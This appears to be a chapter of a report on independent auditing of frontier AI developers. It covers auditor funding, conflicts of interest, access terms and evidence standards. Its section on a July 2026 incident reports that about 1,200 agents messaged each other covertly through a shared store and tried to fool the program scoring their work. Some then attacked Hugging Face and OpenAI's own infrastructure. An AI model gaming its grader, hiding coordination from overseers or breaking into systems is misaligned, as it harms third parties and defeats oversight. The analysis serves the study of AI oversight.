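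The description of elicitation lets the reader compare the team's effort with a real attacker's. The team spent two days working on prompts, far less than the months a criminal group might spend. It also had no helpful-only version of Heron, so the model may have refused some tasks that it could have solved.

The statement also avoids the phrase "low cyber risk". UK AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one isn't enough to judge the others.

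Before testing, the team set its threshold for a longer study. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering such criteria in advance, as scientists do for experiments. They also want each report to give the reason for anything it excludes. Readers would view a lack of biology tests very differently if the developer had refused them than if the auditors had no biologist.

### When a finding expires

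Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports, none of which stated what would make its findings obsolete. They suggest, as examples, substantial further fine-tuning, a change to other parts of the system, or use of the system in a new setting.

Brundage and colleagues prefer "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If any of these changed significantly, the certificate would automatically be suspended or downgraded pending review. Auditors would check things that change slowly, such as company governance, once or twice a year, review training runs and releases when they happen, and monitor the API continuously.

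It's hard to decide which changes are significant. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for how large an error must be to matter, but Brundage and colleagues point out that AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. Few certificates would last a week if every small update cancelled them, but a certificate that lapsed only when the model's name changed could stay valid after the developer removed an important filter.

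A finding can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. UK AISI lists outside developments that may justify a new test, including better software for running models as agents and newly discovered ways around safeguards. If someone publishes a tool that makes Heron twice as good at long tasks, the March result becomes a poor guide to what an attacker can do with Heron.

An unsolicited rater usually can't see when one of the conditions behind a conclusion changes, so listing them is of limited use. Giving the conclusion a fixed expiry date and monitoring the API until then is more practical. A solicited auditor can also require the developer to announce changes. Any expiry date is somewhat arbitrary, but it prevents a company from quoting a three-week test years later.

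### Producing facts and judging evidence

The Heron team produced new facts, while other outsiders judge evidence that a developer or someone else has already gathered. Buck, of Redwood Research, calls the first job fact generation and the second evidence analysis. METR and UK AISI generate facts when they test models for dangerous abilities. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report was evidence analysis, as is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

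Buck finds it odd that papers on auditing, including the one by Brundage and colleagues, so often combine running tests with judging a company's overall risks, because the skills may be very different. Someone who is good at breaking into a company's network may have little to add to the overall judgement. Buck also expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the evidence that matters, because most of it will have to come from the company. But the two jobs can't be completely separated. An AAL-2 auditor judges a company's tests partly by rerunning some of them, and someone who has never run such tests may not know where they usually go wrong.

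The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how developers see outside work. The Forum is an industry body whose members build frontier models, and its report divides outside work by purpose:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own tests and reasoning. A reviewer might ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology.
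- Robustness work tests the model with the outsiders' own methods, or attacks its safeguards.
- Supplementation lends the developer expertise or staff that it lacks.

Much of its technical advice is sound. It says repeating a test often reveals errors in the original or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. It lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common mistakes reviewers find in safety arguments. It also acknowledges that a document review covers one moment and describes how a safeguard is meant to work, which may not match how it works under stress.

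The Forum differs from Brundage and colleagues on how much outsiders should see and who counts as an outsider. It holds that outside assessments complement internal safety work but don't replace it, and that assessors should get only the minimum information they need. This limit protects trade secrets, but a reviewer who sees only what the company considers necessary will struggle to notice what it left out. The Forum would also let sufficiently independent employees do some of the open-ended testing, whereas Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit teams, on their own, too close to the company to give credible assurance.

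Some conclusions also rest on evidence that readers can't see, such as a company's secrets or the auditor's own test questions. Buck uses the term evidence-laundering, without meaning it as an accusation, for an auditor's conclusion that "based on private facts, things look ok". Readers can at least learn from an assurance level how much evidence there was and how the auditor got it, but they still have to trust the auditor's judgement.

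Auditors also have to decide what to conclude when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing a negative conclusion if the company has no good reason for refusing, as financial auditors do. Buck points out that this can make a rater less credible. AI Lab Watch at first gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the site less credible. But if raters use their best guess instead, a company with bad security can get a better rating by disclosing nothing. Raters could avoid much of this trade-off by publishing their best guess and a disclosure score separately.

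### Who has to prove what

Some critics think that evaluations of dangerous abilities do harm however carefully testers report them. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely this is and how to prevent it. Given this, the critics argue, a developer should have to prove that its work is safe before continuing. They think outside evaluations reverse this burden of proof, because companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. They add that test results achieve little without laws that forbid dangerous systems, and that the effort would be better spent getting those laws passed.

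Evaluators reply that they don't certify safety. UK AISI described its tests as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses that decision-makers can use when judging whether the safeguards are sufficient. Defenders of evaluations also argue that a law against dangerous abilities would be hard to pass or enforce if nobody knew how to test for them. They point out that companies in many countries may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so the burden of proof was already on the public before anyone tested a model.

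Who bears the burden of proof matters more when the evidence is weak. Suppose everyone agrees that Heron would be too dangerous if it gave harmful help more than once in 10,000 requests, and a tester finds no failures in 1,000. That result rules out rates much above 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000, but it doesn't show whether Heron is below the limit. Showing that it is would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. With only the 1,000 trials, Heron stays unreleased if the developer has to prove safety, and goes on sale if the public has to prove danger.

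Critics of testing are right that a test that finds no problems can work in a developer's favour without showing that its model is safe. This is a good argument for requiring developers to prove safety, but a weaker one against testing, because that proof would require many more tests. Neither side has offered much evidence on the separate question of whether evaluations have drawn effort away from new laws.

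Reviews of a developer's evidence already put part of the burden of proof on the developer. In a safety case, the developer has to present a structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough, and the reviewer looks for gaps. A missing test then counts against the developer, whereas in an ordinary outside evaluation, a danger that nobody tested for doesn't appear in the results. This has little practical effect if the developer can release the model regardless of what the reviewer concludes.

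## Who pays the auditors, and does it change their findings?

Some AI developers hire and pay the people who test their models, just as banks hire and pay the accountants who check their books. Under this "auditee pays" arrangement, an auditor who publishes bad news can lose a customer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker behind two new laws on AI auditors, raises this problem in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), noting that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate.

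No published study seems to have measured whether payment changes AI evaluators' findings. The best evidence comes from other industries, especially an experiment with pollution auditors in India. This evidence suggests that payment can strongly affect findings when the company also picks its auditor and nobody checks the work.

### Who funds the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, traces the funding behind the tests that developers cite. Its researchers matched each evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it, then identified that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68% were internal, meaning the developer paid for the tests and employed the testers. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, about two per card.

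The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some get money from a developer they help to evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. It is more concentrated than chance would produce, which is to be expected because few funders are interested in AI testing. The concentration is a reason to ask whether funders influence the findings, but it doesn't show that they do.

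The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, which Staufer and colleagues found is often not much. Counting evaluations also gives a short set of questions the same weight as a month of expert attacks. And a map of funding can show who could have influenced an evaluator, but not whether anyone did.

### Donations and free tokens

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* also rules out donations made or directed by frontier companies' employees. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR didn't charge OpenAI for investigating the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

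METR has grown while refusing fees. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. UK AISI also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

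METR needs a lot of money partly because of whom it hires. Barnes, its chief executive, says METR has to compete with AI developers on pay because judging their increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for them. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to find enough researchers even with the new money.

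This small pool of experts creates ties that no rule about donations can remove. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists other ties that can compromise assessors, such as shares in a former employer that they can't yet sell, or the hope of a job at the company they are assessing.

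A donor who fears AI may prefer alarming findings, just as a developer may prefer reassuring ones. Critics have attacked some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long funded work on AI risk. This worry is fair, but donors as varied as METR's would find it hard to coordinate pressure for a particular result.

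METR does accept one thing of value from developers, "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, already mentions compute credits from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Free use can be worth a lot. For example, ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost nearly $360,000 in total.

An evaluator can't pay salaries with free tokens, so they're probably less corrupting than fees, but a developer can withdraw them like any other access. They can also skew a comparison unintentionally, because an evaluator with unlimited free use of one developer's models and a tight budget for another's will probably find more of what the first developer's models can do.

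*IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven AI systems for businesses, needs only a few sentences to disclose its funding and conflicts of interest. Readers can still suspect bias, but they know where to look for it. The paper's authors all work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems and competes with several of the ranked vendors. Iterate.ai paid the whole inference bill of $245.99, and no vendor provided credits, discounts or early access.

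### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known funding dispute in AI evaluation involved FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI released in November 2024. At the time, the best models solved under 2% of its problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support for the benchmark.

Few people noticed until January 2025, when a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

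OpenAI also had access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was holding back a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That score proves little about OpenAI's December result, because OpenAI had tested a different version of o3 and probably used more computing power, and the problem set had since changed. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems.

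Readers of the December announcement couldn't have known that OpenAI, which reported the score, had also paid for the test and could see most of the answers. They might have trusted the score anyway, but OpenAI's contract prevented them from making an informed decision. The payment damaged the benchmark's credibility, even though it may not have changed the score.

Epoch AI now promises in *Support us* to disclose any research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It charges industry partners at least as much as consultants would, and uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research. Its diversified investment portfolio includes semiconductor and AI stocks, which give it a small stake in the industry's success, though hardly enough to motivate it to distort a single benchmark score.

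### Graders that sell something else

An auditor may hope to earn more from a client's other business than from the audit fee. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for evaluations by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Accenture also has an agreement to promote Anthropic's tools, so a harsh evaluation could put more than that fee at risk.

Koivula and Tlaie compare this kind of conflict to the one at Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and sold it consulting. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud that Andersen had failed to stop. In 2002, the United States banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

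Scale AI has a conflict of interest more specific to AI. It sells labelled data for training models (Jamison, 2025, *Scale AI, USAI Safety Institute Partner to Advance AI Model Evaluation*), and its research arm also tests models. In February 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, picked Scale AI as its first independent evaluator.

Such a firm may be grading its own customers' models and, in a sense, its own product. If a developer bought the firm's mathematics data, a high mathematics score for that developer's model advertises the data. If the same experts write the training examples and the test questions, customers' models may do well partly because the test resembles their training data. The firm can also benefit from low scores, because a new test that every model fails creates demand for data that teaches models to pass it.

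In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's founder left to run Meta's AI work. The deal made Meta the largest outside owner of a company that graded models from many developers, including Meta. There's no public evidence that Scale changed a grade for anyone, but readers comparing Meta's models with its rivals' on a Scale leaderboard would want to know about the deal.

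Other evaluators have milder versions of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) appears on a website that also advertises Apollo's product Watcher. If Apollo sells tools for monitoring AI agents, it benefits when people worry about what those agents might do, which gives it an incentive to report alarming findings. Vals AI's investors presumably want growth, and the developers that Vals ranks are among its most obvious customers.

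### When inflating a grade pays

A simple calculation shows when an auditor has a financial reason to shade a result. Suppose she finds something bad about Heron and expects that publishing it will cost her the developer's future business. Call those future fees F. If she softens the finding instead, she keeps the fees, but with probability p someone exposes her, and she then loses L in other clients, lawsuits and reputation. Inflating the grade pays when

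F > p × L

In an example with invented numbers, three yearly audits at $500,000 each make F $1.5 million, and the auditor loses $20 million if someone exposes her.

| Chance of exposure | Expected loss from inflating | Fees she keeps | Better for her purse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | Inflating |
| 7.5% | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | No difference |
| 10% | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | Honesty |

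An auditor who inflates her findings is less likely to be exposed if outsiders can't check her evidence. If she tested the public version of Heron with questions she then published, there might be a 40% chance that someone reruns the test and a 50% chance that the rerun reveals the problem. That makes p 20% and the expected loss $4 million, well above what she would gain by inflating. If she tested a helpful-only version that no outsider can query, only a leak or a disaster would expose her. With p at 3%, the expected loss is $600,000, which is less than the gain.

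METR's October 2026 report on Anthropic is a real case of evidence that readers can't check. METR concluded that AI was roughly doubling the pace of AI research there, and had observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR's refusal of fees is most valuable in this situation, because when p is close to zero, a small F is about the only financial safeguard left.

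The size of L depends on how many other clients the auditor has. Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that a large accounting firm is more trustworthy because pleasing one client puts its income from all the others at risk. Most AI evaluators can't have that protection, since there are only a handful of frontier developers and one of them could easily provide half of an evaluator's income. Even a large client base can fail to protect the public. Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was a huge client for the Houston partners who worked on it.

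Inflation is also usually less deliberate than the calculation suggests. An AI auditor can inflate a rating without falsifying anything. She can stop improving her prompts after two days when another week might have brought out a dangerous ability, accept a narrower scope, or write "limited evidence of risk" where a colleague would have written "some evidence". She may not even notice that she is doing it, which makes exposure even less likely.

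Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman of Fathom fears that evaluators who depend on the big developers for revenue will start "rubber-stamping" their work.

### Rating shopping

Economists developed this reasoning to explain why so many bonds with top credit ratings failed in 2007 and 2008. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models rating agencies that weigh fees against damage to their reputation. Some investors in the model are sophisticated, and others take ratings at face value. Agencies inflate ratings more when there are more trusting investors, and during booms, when fewer failures occur that could damage the agencies' reputation.

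In one model of credit ratings, competition between agencies can make ratings less reliable, because an issuer who dislikes one agency's rating can buy another's. The same could happen with AI audits. Adding evaluators has many benefits, but if developers can choose freely among them, the strict ones may get less work.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. An issuer sees several ratings in private and publishes the highest. This gains the issuer little when the asset is simple, because the agencies mostly agree, but ratings of a complex asset differ more, and the highest may be well above the truth.

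Suppose that honest testers would on average give Heron 70 points out of 100 for safety. If their scores typically vary by 2 points (one standard deviation), the higher of two scores will average about 71, which does little harm. If they vary by 10 points, the higher of two will average almost 76 and the highest of five almost 82, even though every tester is honest. A developer benefits from the same kind of luck when it tests 27 variants of a model, but here it is choosing among testers of a single model.

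AI models look much more like the complex assets. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on a single scoring rule, and evaluators would disagree about much else. Some arrangements also make ratings shopping easy. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* explained that, under the company's agreement with the American institute, developers could take the tests and then choose whether to share the results with the government.

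Selective disclosure misleads only readers who don't know about the unpublished results. A public register where auditors recorded each engagement before testing began would do a lot to stop it. Readers would then see that Heron's developer had hired five auditors and published one report. Drug researchers already register clinical trials for much the same reason.

These are theoretical models, but bond ratings also provide some direct evidence of how payment affects ratings. In the early 1970s, Moody's already charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's until it began charging issuers in 1974, then rose to about the same level. Something else may have changed in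 1974, but Moody's is a useful comparison because it rated the same bonds and had already switched.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Before the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

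Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* how they worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants and picked about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
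3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as you'd expect if the goal was only to pass.

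Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some of them audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This shows that the difference came from the auditors' incentives rather than from some auditors being more honest than others.

The plants also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations across several pollutants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Plants presumably responded because the regulator could fine them or shut them down, and could now use accurate reports to identify which ones broke the rules.

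Because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random, these differences are very unlikely to come from other differences between the two groups. But the experiment introduced all the changes at once, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from central payment, the random assignment of auditors, the repeated measurements or the accuracy bonus. The fixed fee was also more than many plants had been paying, and some of the old fees were probably too low for a proper audit.

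### What carries over to AI

The basic incentive is the same. An AI developer who picks and pays its evaluator can drop her after a bad report, as a Gujarat plant could. If a company sets a score above which it has to delay a release, the results just under that score deserve a second look. (With only a few dozen results, though, a cluster could easily be luck.)

The size of the effect almost certainly doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors sold a legal formality to hundreds of plants in a market where cheating was normal. AI evaluators publish under their own names, and many of them took the job because they worry about AI. Both give them reasons to be honest that F, p and L leave out, so it would be silly to expect half their clean findings to be false.

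Repeating a measurement is also harder. An engineer can put a probe into the same chimney a few days later and compare two numbers in the same unit. A second team testing Heron might use a different harness and get a different answer, even if both teams were honest. A fair re-check would require the developer to keep a frozen copy of the tested version, and the first team to hand over its prompts, settings and logs. The second team could then repeat the original test exactly before running its own.

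The cut in pollution depended on a regulator with power over the plants. A more truthful report about Heron may change nothing if the developer is free to ignore it.

An experiment to test whether payment biases AI audits wouldn't be very hard to design. Several evaluation teams could test the same frozen model for the same length of time. Half of them, picked at random, would hope for further work from the developer, and a neutral body would pay the rest on fixed terms. If the first half reported fewer dangerous abilities, or put less effort into looking for them, that would be evidence of bias. The main obstacle is probably finding enough teams, because with three on each side, one unusually strict team could decide the result.

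### Other ways to pay

Even Anthropic doesn't defend auditee pays as a permanent arrangement. When it announced that it would fund Accenture's work, it gave the importance and urgency of the work as its reason and said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". METR and other nonprofits plan to use their own funds to pilot parts of embedded evaluation. The main alternatives are these:

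| Arrangement | Where the money comes from | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Voluntary payments from developers and donors | No developer pays its own auditor | A large contributor can threaten to leave |
| Levy | Compulsory payments from all developers | Contributors can't leave | It needs a law, and the industry may capture the body that spends the money |
| Insurers | Premiums | The payer loses money if an audit is too kind | Insurers care little about damage above the policy limit |
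| Public money | Taxes | The auditor needs no fee from the industry | Budget cuts and political pressure |
| Random assignment | Any of the above, or the developer | Pleasing a developer doesn't win more work | There are few qualified auditors |

Cost is a poor argument against a levy. A levy of 0.01% of revenue on a developer that takes in $20 billion a year would raise $2 million annually, which Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate is enough for an AAL-2 audit. Accounting offers a precedent, since listed American companies have to fund a board that inspects their auditors' work.

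Insurance has a longer history. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association was the beginning of the TÜV, the group of organisations that now inspect cars and much else in Germany. An insurer wants accurate inspections because it pays for the explosions. But if a policy on Heron pays out at most $500 million, the insurer pays only 1% of the damage from a $50 billion disaster. So insurers are likely to be good at demanding tests for common accidents but much less interested in the catastrophes that many AI evaluators care about most.

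Public money can reach evaluators in several ways. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes tests that a government develops itself from those it develops with contractors and those that third parties develop with grants. Public budgets don't always cover the work, though. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, describes a $200,000 charitable grant to Apart Research for tests of AI manipulation that the EU AI Office needed before it could use its new enforcement powers. Governments also have their own interests, and one that wants AI companies to invest in its country may not welcome a harsh report about them.

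Changing who pays won't help much if the developer still chooses the auditor. An auditor paid by a neutral fund still has a reason to please the company that decides whether to invite her back. According to Reuters, experts worry about the independence of the current reviews because Anthropic and OpenAI pick the reviewers. The Gujarat experiment changed both who paid the auditors and who chose them.

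Random assignment has proved hard to get into law. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain bonds, but the final law only required the securities regulator to study the idea, and the regulator never adopted it. Random assignment is harder still for AI because auditors specialize, and a biosecurity team can't take over a study of deception. But even a random choice among three suitable teams would remove most of the link between a favorable report and the next contract. A fixed term that the developer can neither cancel nor renew would do the same, although the auditor might still hope for other work or a job with the developer.

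Re-checks are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy, because they can help even if developers still choose and pay their auditors. In the invented example, the auditor with secret evidence had a 3% chance of exposure. Suppose a second team, which the developer neither chose nor paid, re-examined a fifth of all findings and caught half of the inflated ones it checked. That would raise the chance of exposure by 10 percentage points, well past the 7.5% at which honest reporting becomes more profitable.

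## What terms do developers set for outside testers?

An auditor who takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access. The developer decides whether to grant her access, which questions she may investigate and often how much she may publish. Testers who buy an account don't negotiate these conditions, but they must still accept the developer's terms.

### Testers with only an account

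The terms of service that every customer accepts forbid much of what a safety tester does. OpenAI's, for example, prohibit bypassing its safeguards or usage limits and reverse engineering its models. Developers have a good reason for such rules, since a tester who asks Heron how to make a nerve agent sends the same messages as a customer who wants to make one. But this also means the developer may suspend the tester's account along with the customer's.

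A tester who sends harmful requests may lose her account halfway through and have results only for the prompts she sent first, though this will probably never happen to someone who measures arithmetic. If she opens a second account to finish, she may break the terms again. Around the end of 2023, the image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen, who was documenting how closely its pictures could resemble film scenes.

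Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send, mostly affect the search for rare failures. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 requires almost 300,000 prompts with no failures. At 5,000 requests a day, that would take two months, and the developer may well have changed the model by then.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for two promises. The legal promise was not to sue people who did safety research in good faith and followed rules for disclosing what they found. The technical promise was not to suspend their accounts for that research. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a developer could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for people, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

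Researchers need developers to promise not to close their accounts over the research, as well as not to sue, because closing an account can end a study. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to some academic research on model safety. Most of the protection other developers offered at the time covered conventional security research, such as finding a way into a company's servers, and it was unclear whether studying a model's harmful answers would qualify.

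### Access before release

A tester with a contract doesn't have to worry about suspension and may get versions of the model that customers never get to use. Such contracts used to be rare. In May 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since.

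Developers have since become more open. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 (copies saved partway through development) as well as the final candidates for release. It named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the independent groups it worked with. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outside assessments of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. But readers can learn little about the quality of the work from a list of testers and topics, because it doesn't show whether a team had four days or four weeks.

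Testers can get more time by starting on an earlier model. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", a model similar to the one the developer planned to release. The results would apply to the released model only if the two were similar enough, and the institute admitted that nobody knew how to define this precisely.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, for instance to stop developers from seeing their test questions. UK AISI suggested that developers could guarantee not to log the tests. Contracts usually cover the developer's secrets in much more detail, which is understandable because a developer has more to lose from a leak than a tester does. But a developer can also use confidentiality to hide merely embarrassing information, and readers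 can't easily tell when this happens.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outsiders work at its offices, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

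They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages by creating folders in a shared software store. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. Many had been given exercises that were impossible because of a mistake, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to find out how that program worked.

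The reviewers learned this from the messages and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. A tester with only API access could have learned almost none of it, because it happened on OpenAI's internal systems and the main model involved had never gone on sale.

OpenAI limited the review to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents from training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The reviewers also couldn't send prompts to the main model, and OpenAI told them that it had locked its own researchers out too. The reviewers could therefore read what the model had done but couldn't test what it would have done in slightly different circumstances.

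The visit was originally planned for two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice, partly because the reviewers had pointed out gaps in their data, for a total of six days on site. The extra time let the reviewers correct an important mistake. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, and the agent that usually used it had organised much of the cheating.

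Three people still could not read everything in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free API credits. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reported. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, noted that the reviewers had relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident.

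The review is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since described a full investigation, in which investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes dealt with the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

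### Pressure on what testers write

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except a general description of its scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. The company allowed 30 in the public report to protect its intellectual property, and the reviewers paraphrased others. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI.

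Another review that summer had stricter terms. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and the reviewers had no independent right to disclose what it had removed. The reviewers said they expected more transparency in future.

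Reuters reported in October, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic had become more flexible by the time it announced its agreement with METR.

It's much harder to show that testers soften their findings in the hope of being invited back. One LessWrong reader argued that OpenAI could punish an unwelcome report by refusing future access, cutting the free credits or keeping everyone out of the next investigation. OpenAI could do all of these things, but the reader offered no evidence that it had threatened to.

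In a footnote to their report, the reviewers (Wijk and colleagues) write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders into future investigations. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their main conclusions.

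This admission is frank, but it doesn't identify which passages would have been different. The findings of fact, which rest on thousands of messages, are probably more reliable than the report's praise for OpenAI's cooperation. Influence of this kind doesn't require a threat from anyone. METR took no fee for the work, so the main things it had to lose were access and working relationships.

### Three dismissals

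On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three employees. They were Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood reviewers during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI told AFP that three employees it had fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

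The three gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason but gave no details, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

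Neither side disputes that contact with an outside evaluator was part of the case, at least for Korbak. They disagree about whether he went beyond what his job allowed, and outsiders can't judge that without knowing what he shared. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, the reports identified neither the information nor the organisation that received it, and the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, hadn't linked the firings to the Hugging Face review.

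The dismissals could affect later audits even if OpenAI was right to make them. An engineer questioned by an auditor now has a reason to say less than the rules allow, especially if she isn't sure where the limit is. The three who were dismissed said they feared that OpenAI's messages about it had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. There's no independent evidence of this yet. A written list of what staff may tell an auditor would reduce the risk.

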